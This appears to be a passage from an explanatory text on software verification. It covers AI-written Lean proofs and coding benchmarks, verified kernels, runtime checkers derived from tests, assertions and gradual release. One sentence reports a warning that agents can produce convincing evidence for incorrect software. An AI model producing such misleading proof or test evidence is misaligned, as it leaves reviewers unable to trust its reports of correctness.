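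Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. In their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote small functions in Lean for 342 tasks with formal specifications. If a function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | First task set, 189 tasks | Second task set, 153 tasks |
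|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 15.3% (Claude), 18.5% (GPT) | 0.7% (both) |
| Passed the tests and proved wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, with no proof either way | 59.8% (Claude), 53.4% (GPT) | 38.6% (Claude), 28.1% (GPT) |

The rest failed their tests or did not compile. Neither model proved any passing program wrong. The researchers accept that most of the undecided programs were probably correct, so the tests may have been quite accurate for these small functions. The experiment mainly measured how badly the models of late 2025 and early 2026 wrote proofs.

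The researchers' case studies are better evidence for their argument. They wrote specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench, all of which had passed the projects' tests. In one, a mathematics library was supposed to list rearrangements in which no element keeps its place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it was right whenever the input was already sorted. A one-line rule distinguishes the buggy code from the fix. The researchers point out that even this rule is incomplete, because a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy it.

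AI systems now write proofs about much larger programs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They worked on the compiled code, the instructions that the computer runs, so a fault introduced by the compiler would not be missed. A proof of security properties does not show that a library returns the right answers.

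Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports a similar project on the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the encryption and 5.3 million to show that the compiled code matched it. The agents passed 1% of the material to people for review. Earlier, people needed six years to prove CompCert, a compiler for the language C, correct.

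Whole programs made of several parts remain harder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Vero*, August 2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 such projects, and the agents still fell short. Agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors in the specifications.

A proof is also only as reliable as the kernel that checks it. In August 2026 Lean's developers dealt with faults in the kernel that could have let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such faults. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof that it accepts no contradictions. Another is a translation into a different programming language, because the same compiler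 fault is unlikely to affect both.

The remaining gap is in the specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified software without human review of the code, but warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. It concludes that people should now concentrate on the specifications. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, likewise writes that commercial verification requires somebody to first define how an application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that happens once people use it. The entrepreneurs Metz quotes include Clark Barrett, a co-author of the Stanford paper, whose company &Truth is building this technology.

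Some behaviour is also hard to specify in the usual form, which relates a function's inputs to its results. *SWE-PROOF* extended its method to 266 larger tasks, and the method failed on 24. In 22 of these, the change had no effect that such a specification could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, and the rest included changes to side effects, a category that includes log entries.

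### Turning tests into checks on the running system

In the study of silent failures in nine distributed systems, most of the broken guarantees already had a test, but the test did not create the conditions that broke them. Those conditions arise in production, so *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues) introduces T2C, a tool that turns existing tests into runtime checkers (code that watches a live system for broken rules).

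One of their examples is ZooKeeper's promise to delete a program's ephemeral node when its session ends. The original test creates a node called `/stest`, ends the session, waits a while and expects the node to be gone. T2C converts it as follows:

1. It finds the line that checks the result and copies it into a new function, with any other lines it needs. The fixed name `/stest` becomes a parameter, so the function can check any node.
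2. It runs the original test and records the operations that ZooKeeper receives before the check: a client opens a session, the client creates a node, and the session closes.
3. It replaces the recorded values with symbols. The checker now applies whenever some session *s* creates a node *n* and *s* then closes.
4. It makes variants with an operation removed, repeated, swapped or added, since real clients will not follow the test's exact sequence.
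5. It discards any checker that does not compile, fails in its own test, or raises an alarm during other tests that should pass.
6. In production, it records the operations that the system receives. When they match a checker's pattern, it runs the check on the real node and alerts the operators if the node still exists.

The tool leaves out operations that change data, such as creating or deleting a file, because a checker should only observe. It waits for real users to perform them.

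T2C turned developers' tests into 672 working checkers for ZooKeeper, Cassandra, HDFS and HBase. The researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported, and the checkers detected 15, typically within a fifth of a second. These included leftover nodes in ZooKeeper and wrong file lengths in HDFS snapshots. Developers had written the underlying tests an average of 3.9 years before the failures. The three other kinds of checker they tried detected only eight failures between them.

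In the five failures that T2C missed, no test covered the broken guarantee, the relevant test had no useful check, or the relevant test was too tangled to convert. For one of these failures, the researchers wrote a short new test, and the checker that T2C made from it detected the failure.

The checkers reduced the systems' throughput by 4.0% on average, and by 9.1% for Cassandra. In 30-minute trials, 0.6% to 3.2% of the checks raised a false alarm. ZooKeeper had 403 false alarms in half an hour, nearly all from two tests, so a team would have to find and switch off the noisy checkers first.

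T2C works poorly when an expected value has no simple relation to the rest of the test. For example, the normal-transfer test of `transfer` expects Anna to have 70, and a tool has to work out that 70 is 100 − 30 before it can check other payments. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this step, and its checkers keep their own running record of what the system's data should be. From 400 tests, it produced 300 checkers that raised no false alarms during the systems' other tests, compared with 88 for T2C. The checkers slowed the systems by between 2.7% and 40.3%, depending on the system.

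### Assertions, gradual release and harm that comes first

A programmer can also write a check directly into the code as an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition does not hold. C programmers often remove assertions from the release version to make it faster, and Java ignores them unless somebody switches them on. In those cases the checks run during testing but not in production.

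An assertion kept in production can prevent harm if it runs before a change takes effect. If `refund` worked inside a transaction and checked just before the end that no balance was negative, the refund that left Ben with −20 would not go through. But someone must decide what happens when the check fails. Stopping the program over one wrong balance would turn a small error into an outage, as some error-handling code in Yuan and colleagues' study did when it shut systems down over minor errors.

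Many invariants are too slow to check on every request. Adding up a million balances after each payment would take far longer than the payment itself, so the bank might do it once a night. If two overlapping payments create 30 euros in the morning, the staff won't find out until the next day, and by then somebody may have spent the money.

Gradual release limits the damage even if nobody predicted the fault. The team gives a new version to a few users, watches for trouble, and then widens the release. Suppose the bank has a million customers and starts with 1% of them. A fault that affects everybody reaches 10,000 people before the bank can stop it. But if a fault affects one customer in 100,000, the chance that it appears among the first 10,000 is only 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the bank would usually release the faulty version to everyone.

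Some faults also do not appear until long after the release. In 2025, Google released faulty Service Control code region by region without trouble because nothing triggered the new code until two weeks later. A team must also be able to detect the problem in its measurements, and Meta uses FBDetect to detect very small slowdowns.

Some harms are also easier to undo than others. If a release slows the system, engineers can roll it back in minutes. They may be able to repair wrong balances if the records are complete, but they cannot undo the theft of customer data. Production checks are therefore much more useful against slowness than against data theft.

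The table compares the methods for the four properties. Every row except the last holds only if somebody has stated the guarantee, and the security entries also require that the tester has thought of the relevant kind of attack.

| Method | Security | Performance | Consistency | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Finds protections that no test covers, but not missing ones | Little, unless tests count work or time | Finds transactions that no test covers | Finds log lines that no test covers |
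| Property-based testing | Access rules, over many generated requests | Growth in work, if the test counts it | Invariants, but mostly without overlaps or crashes | Rules such as "the program logs every refusal" |
| Metamorphic testing | Leaks that appear when a tester compares runs | Growth in work when the data double | Operations whose order should not matter | Little |
| Simulation testing | Attacks that the simulator includes | Overload and retries, approximately | Strong for overlaps, crashes and lost messages | Whether an alert goes off when something fails |
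| Formal proof | Stated rules, for every input | Limits on the number of steps, rarely on seconds | Stated invariants, if the proof covers overlaps and crashes | Possible for required log entries, but people rarely specify them |
| Runtime checkers and assertions | Some breaches, often after the harm | Slow requests, as they happen | Broken invariants under real conditions | Adds alarms for silent failures |
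| Gradual release | Little, because a thief leaves few signs | Strong for slowdowns under real load | Frequent faults, but not rare ones | Missing data, if somebody looks for it |
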